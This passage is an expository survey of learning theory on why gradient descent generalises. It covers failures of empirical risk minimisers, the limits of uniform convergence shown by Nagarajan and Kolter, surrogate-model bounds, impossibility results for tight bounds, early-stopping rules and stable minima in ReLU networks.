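This again happens because, after one full pass, the weights can contain enough information about the whole sample for later steps to lead towards a model that overfits it. Vansover-Hager and colleagues point out that the two phases need different proofs. The argument from fresh examples explains the first pass but fails immediately afterwards. Stability bounds are too loose to explain the first pass but give the correct rate from the end of the second. Neither describes what happens during the second pass.

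### Problems in which every near-minimiser fails

In Feldman's problem the origin is a good ERM, and he asked whether a problem of similar dimension could have only one ERM, and that one overfit. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs such a problem in dimension $6n$. With probability at least 1/2, every weight vector whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum has a constant excess risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already constructed a problem whose only ERM is bad, but its dimension is exponentially large, and some models with a training loss exponentially close to the minimum still generalise.

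The construction splits the weights into two blocks. A linear term in the loss makes the first block record which examples are in the sample. Another convex term connects the blocks so that the training loss is lowest when the second block points towards a vector that is bad for the recorded sample in Feldman's sense. A small quadratic term makes the minimiser unique. Noise alone could not produce this effect, because a linear loss satisfies uniform convergence, so its average over the sample can't favour a bad vector by much.

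The theorem applies to GD whenever GD trains to such a low loss, which happens once $\eta T$ reaches order $n^{1.5}$. Burla and Livni also analysed shorter runs directly. When $\eta T$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, the excess risk of GD on some problem is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta T}{n^{1.5}}},$$

up to a constant ceiling. Before this result, the only known lower bound on the cost of training for too long applied when $\eta T$ was exponentially large in $n$.

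The upper bound from stability is still higher. The table compares the two for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and assuming steps so small that the term $\eta\sqrt T$ is negligible.

| $\eta T$ | Lower bound, $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{1.5}}$ | Upper bound, $\eta T/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | vacuous |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | vacuous |

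The two bounds agree at $\eta T=\sqrt n$ and are furthest apart at $\eta T=n$, where they differ by a factor of $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 here. Between $\eta T=n$ and $\eta T=n^{1.5}$, stability gives no guarantee, but nobody has proved that GD must fail by a constant amount. In dimensions larger than $n$, the other term, $\eta\sqrt T$, has matching upper and lower bounds.

Even less is known about smooth losses. The upper bound is $\eta T/n$ alone, and Burla and Livni's lower bound does not apply. Livni lists the behaviour of GD when $\eta T/n$ is of constant order as an open question. It is also unknown whether there is a problem in which every model with a training loss within, say, $1/n$ of the minimum fails to generalise. Some model within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the minimum always generalises, since GD with tiny steps and regularised ERM both find one.

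### How far this carries over to neural networks

These results show that no class-level bound can fully explain generalisation in convex learning. GD and SGD use the same sample, loss and ball of weights, and differ only in procedure. A bound that depends on the ball alone must be large enough to hold for GD's solution, which generalises badly, so it is too large to guarantee that SGD's solution generalises well.

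These lower bounds don't show that real training problems behave like this. For each sample size, they construct a loss designed to make the optimiser generalise badly, in some cases by storing the sample in the weights and decoding it. Burla and Livni acknowledge that they study generic minimisers but not generic problems. Standard training would not work if a second pass ordinarily did as much damage as it does in the worst case. But engineers routinely train networks for dozens of passes, and the image classifiers of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted every training label and still classified most test images correctly.

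The training loss of a neural network is also not convex. The version of the stability bound that covers non-convex losses requires rapidly shrinking steps and becomes vacuous at moderate values of $\beta$. Uniform stability must hold for every sample, so it can't be small for a training procedure that memorises random labels, such as the one in the random-label experiment.

Weaker notions of stability can depend on the data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) measures the average effect of replacing a training example across samples, instead of the worst case. Its bounds depend on the risks of the models that SGD visits, so they are tighter when some model in the class has low risk. They also don't require bounded gradients. Researchers have also extended stability from a single trained model to the whole set of weights visited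 in a run.

In linear regression, GD generalises by favouring the perfect fit with the smallest norm. A preference for certain solutions is also a popular explanation for the success of SGD, but Dauber and others, cited by Amir and colleagues, proved that it cannot explain why SGD learns in general convex problems, even if the preference depends on the distribution of the data.

Amir and colleagues argue that convex optimisation is a useful model of deep learning because it has more parameters than examples, solutions that overfit and algorithms that avoid them, all without special assumptions about the data. They note that in classification, regression and linear prediction, uniform convergence usually explains generalisation, and any sufficiently accurate minimiser of the training loss generalises. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether repeated passes of SGD can overfit so quickly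 in those settings too, for example with linear predictors of small norm, where every model in the class has a small generalisation gap.

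## Uniform convergence over only the models that gradient descent reaches

A class-level bound can be large because of models that training would never return. Removing those models from the class before taking the supremum should make the bound smaller, and norm-based bounds for neural networks attempt this. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) examines the limiting case, in which the class contains only models that the algorithm returns. It gives classification problems where the test error is close to 0 but the bound is still close to 1.

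### The smallest class that still gives a valid bound

The class has to be fixed before the sample is drawn, so it can't be pruned to the single model that training returned and must contain whatever the algorithm would return on almost any sample.

To make this precise, fix the random seed, so that the algorithm $A$ maps each sample to one model. Choose a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $H_{\mathcal{G}}$ contain the models $A(S)$ for $S$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and nothing else. The largest gap is then

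$$\sup_{S \in \mathcal{G}}\ \sup_{w \in H_{\mathcal{G}}} \big| R(w) - \hat R_S(w) \big|.$$

Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound as the smallest value that any choice of $\mathcal{G}$ can give. Computing it would require knowing the data distribution and every model that training would produce, so it can't be done in practice. It is useful as a lower limit on any bound that controls the generalisation gap in both directions over a fixed class containing the algorithm's output with probability $1-\delta$.

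### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

- The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. It reveals the label exactly.
- The noise part $g$ has $d$ coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $32/d$, independently of the label. Its squared length is therefore about 32.

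Gradient descent starts at zero and takes one step of size 1 to increase $\sum_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$, which gives the weights $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$. The gradient is constant, so more or larger steps would lengthen $w$ without changing any prediction. The signal part of the weights is $2nu$, which points in the correct direction, and the noise part is $\sum_i y_i g_i$, which comes from the noise in the training set.

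A prediction is right when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, the table splits $y\,(w\cdot x)$ into its sources and gives the typical size of the random contribution from other examples.

| Input | Signal | Its own memorised noise | Noise from other examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | ±1 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 | ±1 | about 4 |
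| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28 |

The classifier classifies every training example correctly. It misclassifies a fresh example only when the random contribution falls about four standard deviations below zero, which happens roughly once in 26,000 examples. Memorising the noise does no harm, because the noise in a fresh example is almost perpendicular to everything the classifier has stored.

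Let $S'$ be the training sample $S$ with the sign of every noise part reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric and independent of the label, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. Yet the model trained on $S$ misclassifies every example in $S'$.

This makes the bound nearly vacuous for every choice of $\mathcal{G}$. Suppose $S$ is drawn at random and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $S$ lies outside $\mathcal{G}$ with probability at most 0.05, and so does $S'$, because it has the same distribution. The trained model has a test error above some small $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 0.05, and it gets at least one example in $S'$ right with probability at most 0.05. With probability at least 0.8, none of these four events happens, so some sample in $\mathcal{G}$ must produce a model with a test error of at most $\varepsilon$ and an error of 1 on another sample in $\mathcal{G}$. The bound is therefore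 at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The argument works for any $\delta$ below 1/4. The formal theorem has looser constants than the calculation above and requires about 13.5 million noise coordinates for 1,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

Hoeffding's inequality allows each model its own rare set of bad samples, but uniform convergence allows only one set, with total probability $\delta$, for all models together. Here almost every sample is bad for some model, namely the one trained on its negated copy, so that one set would have to contain nearly every sample.

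No model in the pruned class overfits, since all have tiny test errors. A more precise description of the optimiser's implicit bias can't help, because $H_{\mathcal{G}}$ already uses complete knowledge of it. The standard norm bound also fails. The weights have length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so twice the Rademacher complexity bound is about 1.9 for every $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds with a separate value for each model fail as well, because the value for a given model must hold on nearly all samples, including the bad sample for that model. They extend the result to the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a single trained network.

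These results are consistent with the equivalence between uniform convergence and learnability in binary classification, because that equivalence is about learning under every possible distribution, while the example uses one algorithm and one simple distribution.

### The same effect in trained networks

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. Each input has 1,000 coordinates and lies on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples. They used SGD with a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 64, and stopped once the network classified 99 per cent of the examples with a margin of at least 10.

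The test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. To build a bad sample, the researchers moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and swapped its label. The points are uniform on the spheres, so the new sample has the same distribution as the old one. The network misclassified all of the new sample, even at the largest sample size, although nothing in training had encouraged this. Plots showed that the decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the opposite class.

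Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions cover so little of the input space that they hardly affect the test error, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

The demonstration depends on its settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the bad sample perfectly, so the lower bound no longer applied. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, acknowledges in a blog post that stopping training early may have the same effect while keeping the test error small. So the tightest bound may depend on the stopping time, even with the same architecture and data. The group replies that practical bounds don't use exact knowledge of the distribution, and would still treat the distortions as overfitting even when they don't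 reach the other class.

In a separate experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter measured how existing norm-based bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, then computed the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and similar bounds from other groups, leaving out logarithmic factors. The table uses their fitted growth rates to show the effect of using 16 times as many training examples.

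| Network and batch size | Norm-based bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | multiplied by 6.6 | multiplied by 0.30 |
| The same network, batch size 32 | multiplied by 0.53 | multiplied by 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | multiplied by 0.83 | multiplied by 0.38 |

In the first row, the bound grows as $n^{0.68}$ while the test error falls as $n^{-0.43}$. The growth of the norms outweighs the bound's division by $\sqrt n$. The product of the spectral norms grows in proportion to $n$, and the distance from initialisation grows at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. Even with division by the median margin, which would make the training error term one half, the bounds grow as $n^{0.48}$.

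Centring the norm ball somewhere else would not help either. When two networks started from the same weights and were trained on independent samples, their final weights were farther apart for larger samples, so a ball containing both must also grow with the sample size. Yet every network on the straight line between the two sets of weights had the same test error.

The optimiser strongly affects these bounds, but in the wrong direction. At 16,384 examples, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error fell slightly. Larger batches improved the bounds, as the second row shows, but the bounds still shrank more slowly than the error. The experiments are therefore evidence against particular norms, while the impossibility claim rests on the linear and spherical examples.

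### Bounding the gap in one direction

In those examples, uniform convergence fails because of a model with a test error near 0 and a sample on which it gets everything wrong. The model looks far worse on that sample than it is, but a generalisation guarantee only needs to rule out models that look better than they are. Ebtekar and colleagues make this point about the 2019 result in their paper on universal induction. The 2019 result concerns training loss above population loss. No such result is possible for the gap $R(w) - \hat R_S(w)$ alone, because every model in the pruned class has a population risk of at most $\varepsilon$, so the gap can't exceed $\varepsilon$.

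Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their argument doesn't apply to one-sided bounds, but they call such bounds hypothetical because existing tools control both directions. For example, reversing the sign of every function in a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the bound $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$ limits the average worst gap in either direction. In the linear example, the gap in the harmless direction is close to 1, so twice the complexity of even the pruned class must be close to 1 too. Ebtekar and colleagues note that other methods can bound one direction much more tightly than the other.

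The small one-sided gap in the pruned class doesn't explain anything, because it follows from knowing that all the models have small test errors. An explanation needs a class that we can describe without that knowledge, such as a norm ball. Even one-sided convergence can fail over a norm ball. It did in the regression problem that Ebtekar and colleagues took from *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro.

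That problem has a few signal features with variance 1 and an enormous number of junk features whose variances add up to $\lambda$, which is much smaller than $n$. The smallest-norm weights that fit the training data perfectly use the junk features to fit the noise in the targets, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The noise vector has squared length about $\sigma^2 n$, and fitting it takes weights of squared length about $\sigma^2 n/\lambda$. These weights are spread over so many junk features that they barely affect predictions on fresh inputs, so the population risk is close to $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible.

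The ball that contains this fit is too large for uniform convergence to give a useful bound. In some direction, the features' population variance exceeds their sample variance by order $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. Multiplying this excess by the ball's squared radius gives a worst-case gap of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 100$, that is about ten times the noise variance, ignoring constants.

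Zhou and colleagues repaired the argument by keeping only the models in the ball that fit the training data perfectly, known as interpolators. To see why this works, allow norms up to $\alpha$ times the smallest one and consider another perfect fit. Suppose its signal weights differ by a vector $a$. The signal features then change the training predictions by a vector of squared length about $n\|a\|^2$. The junk features must cancel this change exactly, which costs squared norm of about $n\|a\|^2/\lambda$. The norm limit leaves only $(\alpha^2-1)\,\sigma^2 n/\lambda$ to spend, and therefore

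$$\|a\|^2 \le (\alpha^2-1)\,\sigma^2, \qquad R(w) \lesssim \sigma^2 + \|a\|^2 \le \alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

An interpolator whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum has a risk at most about 21 per cent above the optimum. Koehler, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro extended this to general Gaussian features in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021). Up to smaller terms, every interpolator with norm at most $B$ has population risk at most $B^2R^2/n$, where $R^2$ is the total variance of the features after removing a few high-variance directions. This bound is the square of the familiar $BR/\sqrt n$. In the junk-feature problem, it is again $\alpha^2\sigma^2$.

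This bound depends on the optimiser only through the norm of the fit it finds, so GD started far from zero may get a much higher bound than GD started at zero. The proof assumes Gaussian features, a linear model and a squared loss, so it does not cover the networks in the experiments above.

Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, studied bounds that depend only on the trained model (through its norm, for example), the sample size and $\delta$. They showed that, under a mild condition, any such bound must sometimes stay above a constant while the excess risk of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero. The bound of Koehler and colleagues avoids this problem because it also uses the variances of the features.

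*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative results to one-sided bounds, for a linear problem and for a two-layer network. Each hypothesis class must work for several distributions at once, so it can't be chosen using knowledge of which direction determines the label. For some signal strengths, classifiers with close to the largest possible margin have almost no test error, but a classifier with half that margin can fail badly. A bound that gets gradually worse as the margin shrinks can't describe such an abrupt change.

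### Replacing the trained model with a nearby one

Another reply keeps two-sided uniform convergence and applies it to a different model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model $\hat w$ with a surrogate $Q$, which may be a random mixture of models:

$$R(\hat w) - \hat R_S(\hat w) = \big[R(\hat w) - R(Q)\big] + \big[R(Q) - \hat R_S(Q)\big] + \big[\hat R_S(Q) - \hat R_S(\hat w)\big].$$

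Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle bracket over the class of possible surrogates. The outer brackets measure how much the surrogate differs from the trained model in population risk and in training error. A good surrogate fits the sample slightly worse than the trained model but depends much less on that sample.

They construct a surrogate for a classification problem in which uniform convergence fails for the same reason as in the linear example. Inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learner labels every input correctly except the mirror images of its training inputs, in which every bit is flipped. Its training error is 0 and its test error is at most $n/2^{100}$. However, the mirrored sample is as likely as the original, and the learner mislabels almost all of it.

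The surrogate averages over the classifiers obtained by replacing the first $k$ bits of each training input with fresh random bits. This leaves the population risk unchanged on average. The surrogate almost never misclassifies the mirrored sample, because a redrawn input rarely matches the original in all $k$ bits. With $n = 1{,}000$, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 15 when $k = 10$, 0.014 when $k = 20$ and 0.00001 when $k = 30$, so redrawing 20 of the 100 bits is enough for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

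A surrogate that forgets nothing about the sample is the original learner, for which uniform convergence fails. If the surrogate forgets everything, it doesn't depend on the sample, so the middle bracket averages to zero, but the last bracket then equals the whole gap and the equation gives no information about it.

Negrea and colleagues show that uniform convergence fails for the minimum-norm fit in linear regression with more weights than examples. For any class that contains the fit with probability above 2/3, the average two-sided gap cannot settle at or below 1.5 times the lowest possible risk. In the analysis, they replace this fit with a surrogate, the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the targets. Nobody could train the surrogate, since the noise is unknown, so it exists only in the proof. Under suitable conditions on the feature variances, uniform convergence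 holds for these surrogates.

However, the surrogate's training loss is about $\sigma^2$ while the trained model's is 0, and this difference doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Bounding the difference between the two models' population risks takes a separate calculation specific to linear regression. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses uniform convergence to explain only part of generalisation and relies on other techniques for the rest.

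The linear classifier from 2019 also has an obvious surrogate, the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. The surrogate has very few weights, so an ordinary bound covers it. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this doesn't explain why the original generalises. That also requires a direct calculation showing that memorised noise rarely changes predictions on new data, and this calculation is specific to the algorithm.

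### When a tight bound can exist at all

The failures so far concern uniform convergence, but Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit of about 1/8 that applies to any estimate made from the sample and the trained model.

Suppose a class can label $v$ inputs in every possible way, and the true labelling is chosen at random. Two algorithms fit the sample perfectly. The first happens to favour the true labelling and returns it, so its error is 0. The second returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample, so it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. If the sample size is $n = v/2$, at least half of the inputs are unseen, and the second algorithm's error is about 1/4 or more. In both cases the returned model is a random labelling consistent with the sample, so an estimator that uses only the model and the data can't distinguish the two cases. Its estimate of the error must therefore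 be wrong by at least about 1/8 for one of them.

An estimator that also takes the algorithm as input can distinguish these two cases, but it can still fail on parity functions and, for the same reason, on a generalisation of them. Each generalised function multiplies every entry of an input by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function is either exactly right or wrong about 91 per cent of the time. Suppose an algorithm returns a function from a favoured set whenever one fits the sample. With fewer examples than coefficients, a function outside that set can often produce the same sample. The estimator then has the same information whether the error is 0 or 0.91, so it can't distinguish the two.

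For algorithms whose favoured set has a suitable linear structure, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate is off by about 0.45 or more with probability above 0.4, on average over the possible target functions. Choosing 0 or 0.91 by coin toss would be almost as accurate. The algorithm performs well on its favoured functions, but no bound can certify when it has done so. They therefore recommend either specifying the distributions for which a bound is meant to be tight, or assuming something about the algorithm that rules out learning such sets of functions. They concede that a bound can be useful without being tight everywhere, since one can check its tightness on a given trained model.

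Gastpar and colleagues complement the 2019 example, in which the distribution changes with the sample size, by using the same distributions at every sample size and not restricting the method of proof.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that certain inductive biases make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds. For the algorithm with favoured functions, for instance, replacing one example can leave a sample that no favoured function fits, and the algorithm must then return an entirely different function. Algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds.

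The 2025 paper also relates tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) restates the condition as follows. Tight bounds exist if and only if the variance of the population loss, given the sample, is small. If the data distribution is drawn at random from a collection, this variance is the smallest mean squared error that any estimate of the population loss from the sample can achieve. For example, if the population loss is 0 or 0.91 with equal probability given the sample, the variance is about 0.21 and the best estimate is typically off by about 0.45.

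The linear classifier shows that the form of stability matters. Suppose we train it twice, replacing one training example the second time, and test both versions on the original example with its noise negated. The version trained on the original example outputs about −28 and is wrong, while the other outputs about 4 and is right. The loss changes by 1, so the algorithm fails uniform stability, which must hold for every test example. On the original example itself, the outputs are about 36 and 4, and both versions are almost always right. Averaged over random samples, the change in loss on the original example equals the expected generalisation gap, which is about 1 in 26,000.

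## Stopping times and step sizes turned into smaller classes

Nagarajan and Kolter pruned the class using complete knowledge of what the algorithm returns, which nobody has in practice. A usable bound has to start from a fact about training that theorists can prove. The stopping time and the step size each lead to such a fact. GD can't get far from its starting point in a few small steps, and it can't settle at a sharply curved minimum if its steps are large. Either fact restricts the trained model to a smaller class, to which Rademacher complexity and covering numbers then apply. The resulting bound changes with the training settings.

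### A ball that grows with training time

In the Gaussian-mean example, GD reaches $w_t = c_t\bar z$ after $t$ steps, with $c_t$ rising from 0 towards 1. A fixed ball of radius 10 gave an expected worst-case gap of 3.15 at every step. The smallest ball around the origin that contains $w_t$ has radius $c_t\|\bar z\|$, and the worst-case gap over that ball is about $c_t\,\|\bar z\|\,\|\bar z-\mu\|$. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions and $\|\mu\|=5$, $\|\bar z\|$ is about 5.01 and $\|\bar z-\mu\|$ is about 0.315.

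| Steps of size 0.1 | Radius of the ball | Worst-case gap over the ball | Expected gap of GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.010 |
| Ten | 3.26 | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| In the limit | 5.01 | 1.6 | 0.100 |

The class-level value now grows with training in proportion to the true gap, but it is about 16 times too large at every step. The ball depends on how far GD has moved but not in which direction, so it still contains weights that point along the estimation error.

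This factor matters to anyone who uses the bound to choose a stopping time. The sum of the training loss and the worst-case gap is lowest after about 26 steps, where the excess risk is 0.096. The excess risk itself is lowest after about 52 steps, at 0.050, and training indefinitely does almost as well. The inflated penalty therefore leads to a stopping time that is worse here than not stopping early at all.

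The radius $c_t\|\bar z\|$ also depends on the sample, while the theorem applies only to a class fixed beforehand. The samples on which the bound fails can differ from one radius to the next, so a sample may determine a radius for which the bound fails on that sample. Taking a union over radii, as the norm-based bounds do, fixes this. The Gaussian example doesn't need the union, because its worst-case gap is proportional to the radius, apart from a term that is the same for every model, and a single event therefore covers every radius. Most losses lack this property.

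### Counting the directions that training has fitted

GD fits steep directions long before flat ones, and local Rademacher complexity can express this while a ball cannot. It is the Rademacher complexity of the functions in the class whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most some $\varepsilon$. Theorists usually apply it to differences from the best model, so that a small size means a model close to the best. Bartlett and colleagues used it to obtain rates faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

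For kernel methods it has a simple form. A kernel $k(x,x')$ scores the similarity of two inputs and comes with a norm that measures how rough a function is. Let $\hat\lambda_1 \ge \hat\lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)/n$. A function of norm at most 1 has coefficients $b_i$ along the eigenvectors with $\sum_i b_i^2 \le 1$, and its mean square on the sample is $\sum_i \hat\lambda_i b_i^2$. Requiring this to be at most $\varepsilon^2$ caps the contribution of each direction, and up to a constant the local complexity is

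$$\widehat{\mathcal R}(\varepsilon) = \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min\{\hat\lambda_i,\ \varepsilon^2\}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is large, the cap has no effect, so for linear models with inputs of length $R$ the formula gives $R/\sqrt n$, the familiar norm bound with $B=1$.

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, turned this quantity into a stopping rule. The targets are values of an unknown function $f^*$ of norm at most 1, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. GD starts at zero, and its step sizes may shrink over time. Let $s_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ step sizes. After $t$ steps, GD has fitted a fraction of direction $i$ that lies between half of $\min\{1, s_t\hat\lambda_i\}$ and the whole of it, so it has mostly fitted the directions with $\hat\lambda_i > 1/s_t$ and barely touched the rest. The number of fitted directions is roughly

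$$\sum_{i=1}^n \min\{1,\ s_t\hat\lambda_i\} = n\,s_t\,\widehat{\mathcal R}(1/\sqrt{s_t})^2.$$

Each fitted direction lets in some noise. The resulting error is at most about $5\sigma^2 s_t\widehat{\mathcal R}(1/\sqrt{s_t})^2$, which grows during training. The error from signal that GD has not yet fitted is at most $1/(e\,s_t)$, which shrinks. The rule is to keep training as long as

$$\widehat{\mathcal R}(1/\sqrt{s_t}) \le \frac{1}{2e\sigma s_t},$$

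which keeps the first error from outgrowing the second. With high probability, the mean squared distance from $f^*$ on the sampled inputs is at most $4/(e\,s_t)$ at every step up to the stopping time. Beyond it, a lower bound on the expected error grows with $s_t$. For several standard kernels, the error at the stopping time shrinks at the best possible rate.

In one simulation, Raskutti and colleagues used 100 equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, noise of variance 1, the kernel $\min\{x,x'\}$ and a step size of 0.25. The error was lowest after about 20 steps or slightly earlier. The two largest eigenvalues are about 0.41 and 0.05, and with these values the rule stops after ten steps. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 0.59. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of only 0.083, the mean square of the shallow V-shaped function $f^*$. The guarantee is therefore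 useless at this sample size, although the rule stops at a sensible time.

Over 10,000 repetitions at each sample size, the stopping rule beat stopping based on either a hold-out set of half the data or a standard unbiased risk estimate once there were more than 50 examples. It needs an estimate of the noise variance and assumes that $f^*$ belongs to the kernel's class. Raskutti and colleagues say it's unclear how well the rule would work if $f^*$ were outside that class.

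Only the sum of the step sizes, $s_t$, enters the rule, so 100 steps of 0.1 count the same as ten steps of 1. This sum acts as the inverse of a regularisation penalty, so stopping earlier works much like a heavier penalty on the norm. Kernel ridge regression adds $\|f\|^2/(2\nu)$ to the training loss and fits a fraction $\nu\hat\lambda_i/(1+\nu\hat\lambda_i)$ of direction $i$. When $\nu$ and $s_t$ both equal $1/\hat\lambda_i$, ridge regression fits 50 per cent of that direction and GD with small steps fits 63 per cent. Raskutti and colleagues prove the same kind of error bounds for ridge regression, with $\nu$ in place of $s_t$.

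*Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) uses local Rademacher complexity in the proof that its stopping rule is optimal for various kernels, but not in the rule itself. The rule is based on the minimum discrepancy principle, which stops training at about the point where the training error falls to the noise level. In simulations, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation.

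### A stopping time computed without training

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, use the plain norm ball and avoid the training run altogether. For linear regression, with inputs whose root-mean-square length is at most $C$, they take the bound

$$\text{mean absolute training error} + \frac{2C\|w_t\|}{\sqrt n}$$

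and look for the time at which it first stops falling. GD with very small steps on a squared loss has an exact solution in terms of the eigenvalues of the data matrix. Both terms are therefore known functions of time, and an ordinary equation solver can find the turning point, or an earlier time if the signs of certain terms change first.

The test of the rule used MNIST handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and ten features from the last hidden layer of a small network. Times are in steps of size $10^{-6}$, and the losses are mean absolute errors on test images.

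| Task | Computed stopping time | Best time on test data | Test loss at the computed time | Test loss after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 342 | 356 | 0.1166 | 0.1172 |
| 0 against 1 | 415 | 418 | 0.0582 | 0.0590 |

The computed stopping times are very close to the best ones, but stopping barely matters in these tasks because ten features and 10,000 examples leave little room to overfit. The rule fails where overfitting is a serious risk. When there are more parameters than examples, the norm term grows from the start of training faster than the training error falls, so the rule gives a stopping time of zero. It also gave zero for 512 examples with 256 heavy-tailed features.

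The proof has the same kind of gap as above, because it uses the trained norm as the radius in a theorem about a fixed ball, without a union bound over radii. On the task of telling 3 from 5, the full bound was 0.2138, and a union bound over whole-number radii would add at most about 0.06. It may matter more that the guarantee for linear models covers this experiment only if the network that supplied the features learned them from other images.

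### Minima that a step size allows

Near a minimum $w^*$, the training loss is approximately

$$\hat R_S(w) \approx \hat R_S(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and its eigenvalues are the curvatures. The gradient of this approximation is $H(w-w^*)$, so one step of GD gives

$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (I-\eta H)(w_t-w^*).$$

Along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, the same factor as in the discussion of implicit bias. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, even a tiny displacement grows without limit. At a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, for example, the factor is $-1.5$, and the displacement grows more than 3,000-fold in 20 steps. GD can therefore settle only at minima whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$.

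This condition defines a set of weights that shrinks as the step size grows. To get a generalisation bound, we need to know which functions those weights can represent. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, answer this for networks with one input and one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\varphi(a_kx+b_k) + \beta,$$

where $\varphi$ is the ReLU function. Such a function is made of straight pieces, and unit $k$ changes the slope by $|a_kv_k|$ at its kink.

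For a network that fits every label exactly, the argument takes a few lines. Let $q_k$ be the share of training inputs on which unit $k$ is active, $m_k$ their average distance from the kink and $\bar x_k$ their mean. Averaging the gradient of $f$ over the training inputs gives a vector of squared length

$$1+\sum_k q_k^2\big(a_k^2m_k^2 + v_k^2(1+\bar x_k^2)\big) \;\ge\; 1 + 2\sum_k |a_kv_k|\; q_k^2\,m_k\sqrt{1+\bar x_k^2}.$$

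The inequality holds because the sum of two squares is at least twice their product. With a perfect fit, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least this squared length. Write $g_k$ for $q_k^2m_k\sqrt{1+\bar x_k^2}$, taking the smaller of the values for a unit active to the right of the kink and one active to the left. Combining the inequality with the limit $2/\eta$ gives

$$\sum_k |a_kv_k|\,g_k \;\le\; \frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

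Moving scale from one layer to the other doesn't change this limit, because it leaves every product $a_kv_k$ unchanged. The limit also doesn't depend on the number of units. Mulayoff and others proved the result for perfect fits, and Qiao and colleagues extended it to imperfect ones by adding a term proportional to the square root of the training loss.

The limit is strict for kinks with plenty of data on both sides and weak for kinks near the edges of the data. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, $g_k$ is 0.14 for a kink at 0 but only 0.00017 for one at 0.9. With a step size of 0.4 and a perfect fit, the limit on the total change in slope is 14 if all the kinks are at 0 and more than 11,000 if they are all at 0.9.

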